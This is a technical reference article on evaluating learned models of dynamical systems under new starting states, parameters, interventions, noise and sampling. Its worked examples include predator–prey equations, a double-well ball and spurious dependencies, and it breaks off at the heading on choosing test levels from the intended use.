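# Testing learned models of dynamical systems beyond their training data: new conditions, interventions, noise and irregular sampling

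## What a learned dynamical model is and what it is asked to do

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time by a rule, so that its present condition determines what happens next, apart from random disturbances. Planets, chemical reactors, epidemics and animal populations are examples. Scientists know the rule for some of these and can write it as equations, but for many others they have only recordings. A learned dynamical model is one fitted to such recordings and then used to predict how the system will evolve.

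### State, vector field and trajectory

Take hares and the lynx that eat them. The state of this system is a pair of numbers, H hares and L lynx, and the classic Lotka–Volterra equations give the rate at which each number changes:

dH/dt = aH − bHL

dL/dt = cHL − mL

Hares breed at rate a, and lynx catch them at a rate of b times the product of the two populations. Lynx are born at a rate of c times the same product and die at rate m. The constants a, b, c and m are the parameters. If they are 1, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, with time in years, then at 40 hares and 9 lynx the hares are increasing by 4 a year and the lynx by 2.7. These two rates define an arrow at that point in the plane of hare and lynx numbers, and the same calculation gives an arrow at every other point. The function that gives these arrows is called the vector field. In general notation the system is dx/dt = f(x; θ), where x is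 the state, θ the parameters and f the vector field. The path that follows the arrows from a starting state is a trajectory. Here it is a closed loop in which the hares increase, the lynx increase after them, the hares decline as more are caught, and the lynx then decline for lack of food until the hares can recover.

Since f gives only one direction at each point, two trajectories can never cross. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in arguing for bringing dynamical systems theory into time-series modelling. Checking for crossings also tests whether the recorded variables make up a state. For example, someone who counts only hares will find 40 of them once while the population is rising and again while it is falling, so the count alone doesn't determine what happens next. The usual remedy is delay embedding, which adds past hare counts as extra variables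 to stand in for the missing lynx count.

From such data, a model can learn either the vector field f or the map F that takes one measurement to the next, x(t + Δt) = F(x(t)). Integrating f over the interval Δt gives F. A map is specific to its interval, so one learned from yearly counts cannot forecast three months ahead, whereas a vector field can be integrated to give the state at any time. The map also mixes direct and indirect effects. If A drives B and B drives C, the starting value of A will affect C over a long enough interval, although A does not appear in C's equation. The vector field separates direct effects from indirect ones, but it is harder to obtain because instruments rarely measure rates of change.

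### Four families of model

A neural ODE uses a neural network as f. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, and *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs* (Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus, 2021) describes how to fit one. A numerical solver starts at the first observation and steps forward, using the network to compute the derivative at each state it reaches. The loss is the mean squared difference between the resulting path and the recorded one, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Chen and colleagues compute the gradients by solving a second differential equation backwards in time, so the computer need not store every intermediate step. Fitting a neural ODE doesn't require estimating derivatives from the data or guessing the form of the equations. For a rollout (a forecast that feeds the model's own predictions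 back into it), the user gives the solver a new starting state and runs it forward. The solver can stop at any time, so the measurements need not be evenly spaced.

Recurrent networks learn the map from one step to the next, and they carry a hidden state that holds a memory of earlier inputs. Training all their weights by gradient descent is slow, and on chaotic data the gradients explode unless the training procedure keeps pulling the hidden state back towards the data. A reservoir computer avoids the problem by leaving nearly everything untrained. In the version that Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, set out, the hidden state r follows

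r[i+1] = (1 − α) r[i] + α tanh(A r[i] + W_in u[i+1])

where u is the measured input, α sets how fast the memory fades, and A and W_in are random matrices that never change. Only the output matrix W_out, which turns r into a prediction, comes from the data, through a single ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). During training the recorded series drives the network at every step. During a rollout the network's own output takes its place. The switch needs a short start-up signal, because the hidden state has to fall in step with the system first: Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, used ten observations from each new trajectory in one of their experiments. A "new starting state" for a reservoir computer is therefore usually a short stretch of new trajectory, which is more than a neural ODE gets when it observes the full state.

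Library-based models assume that the equations are short. The best-known method is SINDy, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data*. The modeller lists candidate functions, computes them at every recorded state, estimates the derivatives, and regresses these on the candidates. The algorithm then sets every coefficient smaller than a threshold to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until the selection stops changing. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019) illustrates this with the predator–prey equations, using the library 1, H, L, HL, H² and L² in the notation above. A successful fit keeps H and HL for the hares, and L and HL for the lynx. With the numbers above, a threshold of 0.05 would delete the 0.02 in front of HL in the lynx equation, and with it the lynx's whole dependence on hares.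 That coefficient is small only because HL is large, which is why Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, advise rescaling the candidates before the regression. A solver rolls out the finished model like any other equation.

Pretrained time-series forecasters are large networks that developers train once on a huge collection of unrelated series. The user supplies a stretch of the new series as context and refits nothing. TimesFM, for instance, was trained on 100 billion time points, according to *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026). These models produce forecasts in different ways. The original Chronos turns values into tokens, as a language model does with text, and samples future tokens one after another. TimesFM 2.5 predicts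 a patch of several values at a time and continues from there, while Chronos-Bolt produces its forecast in one pass, as *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) explains. In that single pass, Chronos-Bolt doesn't feed predictions back in, so it does no rollout in the strict sense. Many of these models also treat each variable as a separate series, so in the example above they would forecast hare numbers from past hare numbers alone. Newer models can use related series together. Chronos-2, for example, has a layer that passes information between them, as *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes.

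### Attractors, basins and chaos

Picture a ball that rolls with friction in a landscape of two valleys with a hump between them. Its state is its position x and its velocity y. Norton and colleagues test their reservoir computer on equations of exactly this kind, the unforced Duffing system:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10

From almost every starting state, the ball comes to rest at the bottom of one of the two valleys, at x ≈ −3.16 or x ≈ +3.16. Each of these resting points is an attractor, a set of states towards which trajectories settle, and all the starting states that lead to it make up its basin of attraction. Because a state includes velocity as well as position, a ball in the left valley with just enough speed to clear the hump once belongs to the basin on the right. The starting states from which the ball would stop exactly on top of the hump lead to neither attractor and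 form the boundary between the basins.

An attractor can also be a cycle, such as a steady heartbeat, or a chaotic set, on which the motion stays within bounds but never repeats. The loops of the hare and lynx equations are not attractors, because every starting state has its own loop and neighbouring loops do not converge. Several attractors can coexist under the same parameters, and Durstewitz and colleagues say this is usual in complex systems such as the brain and the climate.

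Chaos means that small differences grow exponentially. Two trajectories that start a distance δ apart are roughly δ·e^(λt) apart at time t, until the gap is as wide as the attractor. The rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value indicates chaos. For the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection that is the field's standard example, λ is about 0.87. An initial error of one thousandth of the attractor's width therefore grows to the full width after about 8 time units. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only 2.6 units. Even a perfect model will diverge from the true trajectory if its starting state is slightly wrong, so point-by-point error eventually stops being informative. Jalan and colleagues describe a simple check for chaos in which a fitted model or a known system is run twice from nearly identical states to see whether the two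 trajectories converge or separate. The final distance shows only whether there is chaos, not how strong the instability is, because once the trajectories have separated it mostly reflects the size of the attractor.

### Forecasting a series and reconstructing a system

Forecasting a series means predicting its next values. Reconstructing a system means finding a model whose own trajectories behave like the system's, including in the long run, when they should settle on the same attractors and spend the same share of time in each region. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) set a stricter ideal, topological conjugacy, which requires a continuous and reversible change of coordinates that turns the trajectories of one system into those of the other. They argue that a proper reconstruction should also forecast well, but that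 a model optimised for forecasting need not reconstruct the system. Brunton and colleagues make a similar point with Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses described the orbits the planets were already on, while Newton's laws also covered bodies pushed off course, and engineers could use them to land a spacecraft on the moon.

Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, gave pretrained forecasters 2,000 steps of context from each of 54 simulated systems and compared them with DynaMix, their own small model, pretrained for reconstruction on 34 other simulated systems. Ten steps ahead, DynaMix was about as accurate as the best forecasters. Over 10,000 steps, it matched the shape of the attractor and the mix of frequencies clearly better than they did. On Lorenz-63, a version of Chronos mostly repeated a stretch of its context.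 Its forecast had a Lyapunov exponent near 0.02, which means almost periodic motion. The true value is 0.87, and DynaMix reached 0.96.

These results come from the winning model's developers, who tested it on simulated systems like those it was trained on. Their results on real data are more mixed. On hourly road traffic, Chronos beat DynaMix on both long-term scores and on forecast error. Traffic has a strong weekly cycle, so repeating the context forecasts it well. Durstewitz and colleagues also address the objection that real series come from noisy, high-dimensional and only partly observed systems, for which outside events may matter more than any reconstructed dynamics. They reply that the training methods cope with noise and many dimensions, and that delay embedding helps with the unobserved part. They grant that wanting only a short-term forecast is valid in principle.

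A model that reproduces a system's attractor can still have the wrong vector field away from it. Aliee and colleagues prove that different vector fields can generate exactly the same recorded trajectory.

### What "in-distribution" means for a trajectory

In most of machine learning, a test example is in-distribution when it is drawn from the same source as the training examples, independently of them. Göring and colleagues use the basin of attraction to decide whether trajectories share a source. All trajectories in one basin end up with the same long-term statistics, so a new starting point counts as in-distribution only if it lies in the training basin. Two balls released very close together can start in different basins, so one may be in-distribution and the other not, even though both follow the same equation with the same parameters. Other researchers base the distinction on parameter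 settings instead.

The basin definition is broad enough to include initial states that lie in the right basin but far from every recorded state, where the model has no data. Such gaps in the data arise easily because systems often settle quickly, so recordings contain little of the approach to the attractor.

The independence assumption fails because each point on a trajectory follows from the one before. Counting hares and lynx daily instead of monthly gives about thirty times as many rows of data, but they all lie on the same closed curve in the plane. If random rows are held out for testing, each one sits between two neighbours from the training set, so a model can appear to predict them when it is only interpolating. The effective sample size is often closer to the number of separate trajectories than to the number of rows. Chaotic systems are a partial exception because one long trajectory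 eventually covers the whole attractor, though it adds no information about states outside it. Li and colleagues warn that recordings that are too short, or that start from too narrow a range of states, can lead SINDy to the wrong equations. When new data are hard to collect, they recommend many short trajectories spread over the state space rather than a few long ones.

### Uses that need more than a forecast

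An operator who wants to know tomorrow's electricity demand on an ordinary day needs only a forecast under familiar conditions. Durstewitz and colleagues give the example of patients with long Covid or mental health problems, for whom daily ups and downs matter less than whether a drug changes the long-term course. A model used to plan their treatment has to predict a course that the recordings may not contain.

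Aliee and colleagues, whose applications include gene regulation, define a variable intervention as holding one variable at a chosen value while leaving every other equation unchanged. Knocking out a gene, for example, amounts to holding its activity at zero. In the hare and lynx system, the equivalent is removing all the lynx. The true equations then reduce to dH/dt = aH, and the hares multiply without limit. If the recorded loop never came near zero lynx, the data don't determine what a flexible model will predict there, however well it fits the loop. Aliee and colleagues distinguish this from a system intervention, which changes the equations themselves, as when a chemist raises the temperature and all the reaction rates change.

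Engineers use learned models to simulate actions before taking them. Li and colleagues extend SINDy with a control input u, so that dx/dt = f(x, u), and pass the result to a predictive controller, which uses the model to predict a short way ahead and choose which input to apply. In reinforcement learning, a SINDy model can replace costly trials on the real system. Both uses require the model to predict the effects of inputs that nobody has tried in the states being simulated. Both also select for the model's errors, because the search keeps whichever input has the best predicted outcome, and an error can make an input look better than it is.

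## Why accurate forecasts can rest on wrong dependencies

The model errors that a planner exploits may never show up in a forecast score. A model can reproduce every recorded trajectory and still rely on a spurious dependency, a link from one variable to another that does not exist in the system. This can happen with only two variables.

### Two systems that share a trajectory

Suppose that two quantities decay independently of each other. Writing a prime for the rate of change, the true system is

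x1′ = −x1

x2′ = −x2

A rival model swaps the variables, so that each falls at a rate set by the other:

x1′ = −x2

x2′ = −x1

Both dependencies in the rival model are wrong. But if the system starts at (1, 1), the two variables are equal, so the two models give the same rates and the variables stay equal. Both models then give x1 = x2 = e^(−t) for all later times, so we cannot tell them apart by recording this trajectory for longer, more often or more precisely.

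The table shows the value of x1 after two time units in four tests. It includes a third model, the "even split", in which both variables fall at the rate (x1 + x2)/2.

| Test | True system | Swapped model | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (1, 1) | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Start at (2, 2) | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Start at (1, 0) | 0.135 | 3.76 | 0.568 |
| Start at (1, 1), then hold x2 at 0 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.368 |

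All three models pass the test starting at (2, 2), even though both values are twice as large as any in the training data. Both wrong models fail from (1, 0), where each value is within the training range. In the swapped model, the sum of the two variables decays as e^(−t) but their difference grows as e^t. If the variables start equal, their difference stays zero.

The models agree exactly when x1 = x2, so a shift is informative only if it makes x1 and x2 differ. Holding x2 at 0 does this immediately by moving the state to (1, 0). Doubling the starting values or the forecast horizon leaves x1 and x2 equal.

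How far the state moves from that set also matters. Starting from (1.001, 0.999), the swapped model is off by only 0.007 after two time units, but after seven it predicts 1.10 when the true value is 0.0009. From the same start, the even-split model's error never exceeds 0.001, so ordinary measurement noise would hide it at any horizon.

### How common the ambiguity is

Aliee and colleagues prove that different vector fields can share a trajectory. Their example is the swapped pair with plus signs in place of minus signs, so the variables grow. One trajectory therefore may not be enough to identify even a linear system, x′ = Ax, where each rate is a sum of the variables weighted by the entries of the matrix A. The proof assumes a noise-free recording in continuous time, so more data points from the same trajectory would not help.

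Aliee and colleagues prove that preferring the simplest system that fits, as SINDy does, doesn't restore uniqueness. In the decaying example, a linear model reproduces the trajectory from (1, 1) whenever the two weights in each equation add up to −1. The true system does this with two links, but so do the swapped model, a model in which both variables follow x1, and one in which both follow x2. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights, the usual stand-in for counting links, doesn't help either, because the true system, the swapped model and the even split all reach the smallest possible sum, 2. A penalty on squared weights has a single minimum, but this is the even split, which uses all four possible links when only two exist.

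In practice, Aliee and colleagues often recovered the right system. They trained neural ODEs with a sparsity penalty on simulated data, including random linear systems of 10, 20 and 50 variables with at most 200 observations each. Without noise, they recovered most of the true links. On a two-variable spiral with cubic terms, they also recovered the coefficients. On the predator–prey equations, the network's sensitivity to each population followed the pattern of the true equations, and its forecasts under interventions had the right general shape. They concluded that non-uniqueness was not a serious obstacle in these experiments.

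Their use of random matrices may explain much of this. *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (2022) gives the condition for identifiability, which Stanhope and colleagues derived in 2014. A full trajectory starting at x₀ identifies a system of d variables if and only if the vectors x₀, Ax₀, A²x₀, …, A^(d−1)x₀ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the decaying example, Ax₀ is −x₀, so the condition fails.

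*Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) gives the condition in geometric form for systems with distinct eigenvalues, which are the growth rates along the system's special directions. The starting point must not lie in a smaller subspace, such as a line or a plane, that trajectories never leave. A matrix with random entries almost never has repeated eigenvalues, and a random starting point almost never lies in such a subspace. Aliee and colleagues therefore say in the 2025 revision of their paper that their counterexample probably needs fine-tuning, since almost all linear systems are identifiable from almost all starting points.

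That reassurance applies to dense systems, in which most variables affect most others. Aliee and colleagues left the sparse case open, and sparse matrices are more likely to have repeated eigenvalues. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) shows that sparse systems have a nonzero probability of being unidentifiable from one trajectory, at levels of sparsity that matter in practice. Current estimation methods also failed to identify such systems in the paper's experiments.

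If two variables have no inputs, both stay constant, and no recording can show which of them a third variable depends on, so a model can forecast accurately while relying on the wrong one. In a ten-variable system where each of the 100 possible links, including those from a variable to itself, exists with probability 0.1, at least two variables have no inputs in about 91% of cases. Real variables usually decay or feed back on themselves, so this failure is rarer than the figure suggests.

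Nonlinear systems have less theory behind them, but the form of the model clearly matters. The earlier hare and lynx library has no terms higher than squares and products. If two different hare equations built from it give the same rate of change at every recorded state, their difference is a quadratic expression that equals zero at all of those states, so the states must lie on an ellipse or another conic section. The predator–prey loop is not a conic section, so a noise-free recording of one loop determines the coefficients. However, small loops around the balance point of 25 hares and 10 lynx are nearly ellipses, and a little noise makes the coefficients ambiguous again. A neural ODE has no fixed form, so one loop strictly determines its vector field only on the loop itself. Aliee and colleagues' network may have succeeded on this system partly because small networks tend to fill gaps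 smoothly.

### Variables that move together

The two-variable example is an extreme case of a common problem, in which variables rise and fall together throughout the training data. *Causal Local States* (Braun, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of variables that all drive the same target and have synchronised, so that each is a smooth function of any other. One member is then enough to predict the group's combined effect on the target, and adding the others barely improves the forecast, even though they drive the target too. A model that uses only one member will forecast well until something breaks the synchrony.

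Braun and colleagues also measured how much individual connections matter to a forecast. They simulated the UK power grid as 120 coupled oscillators with 165 connections, and compared a model that had the true network with models that each lacked one connection. Removing some connections changed how long the forecast stayed accurate at many nodes, while removing others changed this at only a few. A missing dependency can therefore have very little effect on the average forecast error.

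Aliee and colleagues encountered the same problem in gene-expression data from mouse blood cells. Biologists know that the genes Gata1 and Gata2 regulate the haemoglobin genes. In the data, the haemoglobin genes resembled each other more than they resembled either regulator, so a model could easily have linked them to one another. In the fitted model, however, their changes depended mainly on Gata1 and only slightly on Gata2. Aliee and colleagues suspect that Gata2 acts with a delay their equations cannot represent.

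### A hidden common driver

A variable that nobody measured can make a false link useful. In an example from Braun and colleagues, a hidden variable H takes a fresh random value at every step, with mean 0 and variance 1. It reaches X after one step and Y after two:

X(t) = H(t − 1) + noise

Y(t) = H(t − 2) + noise

X has no effect on Y, but X(t) helps to predict Y(t + 1) because both contain H(t − 1).

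Suppose both noise terms in the equations have variance 0.25. Y's own past contains only older values of H, so without X the best forecast of Y is always 0, with a mean squared error of 1.25. The best forecast that uses X is 0.8 times X, which lowers the error to 0.45. Removing the false link would nearly triple the error, so any procedure that selects inputs by forecast accuracy will keep the link.

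Now suppose an experimenter holds X at 3. The model forecasts 2.4 for Y at every step, while the real Y still varies around 0. The mean squared error rises from 0.45 to about 7.

This example also shows why recovering the true network and forecasting well can conflict. If the recordings include every relevant variable and the data are unlimited, nothing improves the forecast of a variable beyond knowing its direct causes. But if a common driver of X and Y is missing from the recordings, X can help predict Y without causing it, and a causal-discovery algorithm that correctly leaves out the link from X to Y discards useful information. Someone who only needs forecasts under unchanged conditions may reasonably keep the link, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if X were changed from outside.

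### A variable's own past

When measurements are frequent, a variable's next value is close to its present one. In the decaying example, if x1 is measured every 0.01 time units, each value is about 99% of the one before. A model can predict the next value almost perfectly from x1 alone, so its one-step error hardly depends on which other variables it uses.

Braun and colleagues showed this by simulating two unconnected chaotic systems, a Lorenz system and a Rössler system, each with three variables. They predicted one Lorenz variable from its own past plus either the other two Lorenz variables or the three Rössler variables. Both versions reproduced the trajectory when given the true values at every step. When the researchers withheld the target variable's own past, the version with the Rössler variables could no longer follow the trajectory. Across all possible sets of inputs, those with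 both of the other Lorenz variables now had errors several orders of magnitude lower than those with neither.

Statistical measures of influence are not a safe substitute for this comparison, because they can score unconnected variables above true causes. In the same simulation, Braun and colleagues computed transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's past reduces uncertainty about another's next value when the other's own past is already known. For one Rössler variable, a true cause scored 0.37, while the three unconnected Lorenz variables scored between 0.42 and 0.46.

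Their method, causal local states, uses such scores only to rank the candidates. For each variable, it trains forecasting models on increasingly long lists of the top-ranked candidates and picks the shortest list that gives nearly the lowest error. It then removes inputs one at a time, as long as the error rises by no more than a few per cent. With up to 90 variables in the combined Lorenz–Rössler simulation, the lists contained on average over 80% of the correct partners and almost no inputs from unconnected systems.

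The results were less clear-cut on Lorenz-96, a ring of 40 variables in which each depends on three neighbours and itself. The method found every true neighbour in all ten runs, but it kept an average of 8.25 inputs per variable instead of three. Most of the extra inputs were nearby on the ring. Forecasts stayed accurate for 5.31 Lyapunov times, compared with 5.18 for a model with the true network. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time. Both figures varied by more than 0.6 between runs, so forecast accuracy gives no reason to prefer the true network.

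Braun and colleagues suggest that the nearby variables carry real information about the target, though they don't rule out mild overfitting. Delay embedding relies on the same kind of redundancy when it uses past hare counts in place of missing lynx counts. This redundancy helps a forecaster with few instruments, but it also lets the model get the same information from the wrong variables. Braun and colleagues ran all their tests on simulated data, including the power grid, where only the network's layout was real.

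### Planetary orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the same gap in a much larger model. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the recorded points. A model that tracked masses and distances should have needed few examples, but the transformer's force predictions were poor.

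In a larger version of the test, Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that summarised the predicted force sizes. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a single mass. They ran the same search on a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law in every sample, so the task was solvable with the right inputs.

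They also checked whether the network grouped orbits by physical state. They made 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the true state as the target, and retrained the network separately on each. The retrained networks often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The results were nearly the same for systems of two bodies with comparable masses, so using a heavy sun and light planets does not explain the failure.

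Vafa and colleagues left out the weak pull between planets, so nearly all the training orbits were plain ellipses. A model that has seen a long stretch of an ellipse can forecast the rest by continuing the curve, without computing any force. On such data, this geometric rule and the law of gravity give the same positions, as the swapped and true systems do on the line x1 = x2. Training on ten million solar systems adds variety, but almost none of it helps distinguish the two rules.

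Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that design choices caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, without encoding which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained codes preserved positions only roughly, which makes distances hard to compute and forces harder still. They trained their own transformers on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs to keep rollouts from drifting.

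They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a linear readout of the network's internal activity recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to forecast the orbit in principle, because they determine the planet's position and velocity. Yet the models with longer histories forecast more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their greater robustness to noise. Choosing between these models by forecast error would therefore select one that predicts by continuing the ellipse.

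Neither experiment establishes what the networks compute. A network could contain usable information about the dynamics that brief retraining on forces does not reveal. Conversely, as Vafa and colleagues point out, a linear readout can find information that the network never uses in its predictions. Liu and colleagues also used data with a single fixed gravitational strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the network did not need to infer any masses. They suggest that force-based models will perform better in unfamiliar situations, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

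Pushing a planet halfway through the recording would be a more direct test. The planet would move onto a new orbit, and a model that fits one curve to 100 past positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. A model that uses only the last two positions should predict accurately again once both were recorded after the push.

### What breaks the ambiguity

Varied starting states help when they take the system through states where the rival models disagree. In the two-variable example, adding (2, 2) to (1, 1) doesn't help, because both lie on the same line through zero. Only one linear model fits the trajectories from both (1, 1) and (1, 0), although many fit either one alone, because the true system moves in a straight line towards zero from any state. If the swapped model were true, (1, 0) alone would be enough, because its trajectory curves and spans both dimensions. For a flexible nonlinear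 model, new starting states determine the vector field only near their trajectories, and starts in one basin of attraction provide little information about another.

Process noise, meaning random disturbance that enters the system itself, can also distinguish the true system from the swapped model, without any new experiment. If x1 and x2 receive independent disturbances, they no longer stay equal. Each gap between them then shrinks in the true system, but would grow in the swapped model. The disturbances also keep the system moving after it would otherwise have settled at zero. With frequent, error-free measurements, 50 time units of such data give an estimate of each weight with a standard error of about 0.2, however strong the disturbances are. This is small enough to tell a weight of −1 from a weight of 0.

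But the disturbances must differ between the variables, because one that affects both equally leaves them equal. Measurement noise doesn't help either, because it moves only the recorded values off the line while the system stays on it.

Recordings from several environments, such as different temperatures or laboratories, help if the environments change some equations but not others. Suppose that x2 decays twice as fast in a second environment while the equation for x1 stays the same. From (1, 1), x1 still falls to 0.135 after two time units, but the rule x1′ = −x2, given the new values of x2, would predict 0.509. An environment that doubles both decay rates would not reveal the error, because the variables would again stay equal.

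Training from more starting conditions does not reveal a hidden common driver. In the example with H, X is useful for predicting Y because H varies, so extra data of the same kind only confirm that X predicts Y. A change of environment can expose the hidden driver. If the variance of the noise in X rises from 0.25 to 1, the best weight on X for predicting Y falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the way Y is generated has not changed. Measuring H or setting X from outside the system would expose the hidden driver more directly.

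Aliee and colleagues discuss training on several experiments at once to find the model that stays the same across all of them, an approach they take from Pfister and colleagues. They leave open whether this would overcome their non-uniqueness results. The two-variable example suggests that the answer depends on which equations the experiments change, and that someone has to know or assume which ones stayed the same.

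## Deciding which shifts to test

Both tests in the two-variable example used new starting states, but the test from (1, 0) exposed both wrong models and the test from (2, 2) exposed neither. A claim that a model generalises is therefore of little use without a description of what differed between training and test.

### Describing a test condition

Two processes produce a recorded trajectory. The system evolves:

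dx/dt = f(x; θ), with x(0) drawn from P₀ and t running from 0 to T

and someone measures it:

y_k = h(x(t_k)) + noise

P₀ is the distribution of starting states and T is the horizon. The function h maps the state to what the instruments record at times t₁, t₂ and so on, such as the number of hares but not lynx. An intervention may override part of the first line, for example by holding one variable fixed. The strength of any process noise counts as part of the equations.

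A test condition is fully specified by the horizon, the distribution of starting states, the parameters, the equations and any intervention, together with how the system is measured (the measurement function, the noise and the measurement times). Comparing each item with its counterpart in the training data shows what has shifted.

Each level below changes one item on the system's side of the list. The examples use the ball that rolls with friction between two valleys, with every training trajectory ending in the left one.

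| Level | What differs from training | Example with the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: held-out trajectories of the same kind | New releases from the same range of positions and speeds |
| 1 | Longer horizon | Follow the ball for three times as long |
| 2a | New starting states, in a basin seen in training | Release it higher on the left slope, so that it still stops in the left valley |
| 2b | New starting states, in an unseen basin | Release it where it will stop in the right valley |
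| 3 | New parameter values | Double the friction |
| 4 | New equations or a new system | Add a third valley, or replace the ball with a pendulum |
| 5 | Intervention on a variable | Drag the ball along at a constant speed, whatever the slope |

This arrangement is specific to this reference and is not a standard in the field. The level numbers do not rank difficulty. For example, a slight change in friction (level 3) may do much less harm than an unseen basin (level 2b).

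Some shifts are hard to classify as level 3 or level 4. For example, setting the friction to zero is formally a parameter change, but it removes a term from the equations, and the ball then never comes to rest. It is safer to report such a case as level 4.

Noise and sampling are observation conditions, and a tester can combine them with every level. They can affect the training data, the short context a model receives at test time, or both. Giving a noisy starting measurement to a model trained on clean data is a different test from training the model on noisy data, so the description has to cover both the training data and the test-time context.

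It should also state what information the model gets about the new condition. A zero-shot test uses the model without refitting it, though the model may receive a short context. An adaptation test first refits the model on some data from the new condition. At level 3, some models also take θ as an input. A model that gets neither θ nor any new data has no information that the friction has doubled, so it can at best forecast the old system.

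### How other schemes divide the same ground

The variable interventions of Aliee and colleagues are level 5, and their system interventions cover levels 3 and 4. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, use "intervention" more broadly. An intervention can replace a variable's starting value, its equation or both, so levels 2 to 5 are all interventions. One of their predator–prey examples combines levels 2 and 3 by halving the prey's growth rate and raising the initial number of predators from 1.5 to 2. Their framework adds measurement noise after the intervention has acted on the system, which is a good reason to list the observation conditions separately.

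One parameter can also affect several equations. In their version of the predator–prey model, a single rate sets both how fast prey disappear and how fast predators multiply, so changing it alters both equations, whereas changing the prey's growth rate alters only one. A shift that changes two equations together may not reveal a spurious dependency, as happened when both decay rates were doubled in the two-variable example.

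Holding a variable perfectly still is an idealisation. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) describes real interventions as extra forcing terms that push a variable towards a target, and treats a perfect hold as the limit of an infinitely strong push. Level 5 therefore includes both pushes and holds, and the description of a test should state the strength of any push.

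Other schemes are coarser. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environmental shifts, such as new physical parameters or boundary conditions, from temporal shifts that develop as a system evolves over a long time. These correspond roughly to levels 3 and 1, and neither clearly covers new starting states. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) sets separate tasks for noise, limited data and changed parameters.

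The closest parallel is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify a shift by the component that changes: the starting states, the observations, how the agent's actions are carried out, the dynamics or the rewards. They treat unfamiliar data as an effect of such a change, not a kind of shift. They also record whether the change happens between training and use or while the agent is running. The same distinction applies to a forecast, because friction that doubles halfway through a rollout poses a different problem from friction that was double from the start. None of the studies they selected for comparison tested a change in the observations.

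### When the best method depends on the level

*OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) tested the same three methods under several kinds of shift. One was a library-based model on its own. The other two added a neural network to capture whatever the library's functions could not express. Such a network can also relearn terms that the library already covers. To prevent this, one hybrid penalised the size of the network's output, and the other, OrthoReg, penalised the overlap between that output and the library's functions.

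They distinguish four regimes: trajectories like those in training (level 0), the same trajectories continued past the training horizon (level 1), starting states outside the training range (level 2), and changed parameters (level 3). For the ball between two valleys, the new starting states are in the unseen valley, so the same regime covers level 2b for that system and new starting ranges for the others.

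The table ranks the methods from lowest to highest error, measured in the state for the ball and in the predicted rates of change for the other systems.

| System | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Library, size penalty, OrthoReg | Library, size penalty, OrthoReg | OrthoReg, size penalty, library |
| Pendulum | Library, size penalty, OrthoReg | Library, size penalty, OrthoReg | OrthoReg, size penalty, library |
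| Ball in two valleys | Library, size penalty, OrthoReg | OrthoReg, size penalty, library (unseen basin) | Nearly equal |
| Predator and prey | Equal | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |

In the epidemic model, OrthoReg's error on familiar trajectories was about 43 times that of the library alone. With new parameters, the ranking of the three methods reversed completely, and the library's error was about eight times OrthoReg's. Someone who chose a method by its score on held-out trajectories would have picked the worst of the three for a new disease. On the pendulum, a longer horizon alone reversed the ranking.

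The result for the unseen valley is less certain than the table suggests, because the errors of the two other methods varied so much between runs that their ranges overlap OrthoReg's. OrthoReg's clearest advantage there was that its errors varied less. At level 3, the fitted vector fields can't account for a changed parameter without refitting, because they take only the state as input. Their scores therefore measure how well a model of the old system predicts the new one, and even a perfect copy of the old system would make some error.

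### Choosing levels from the intended use

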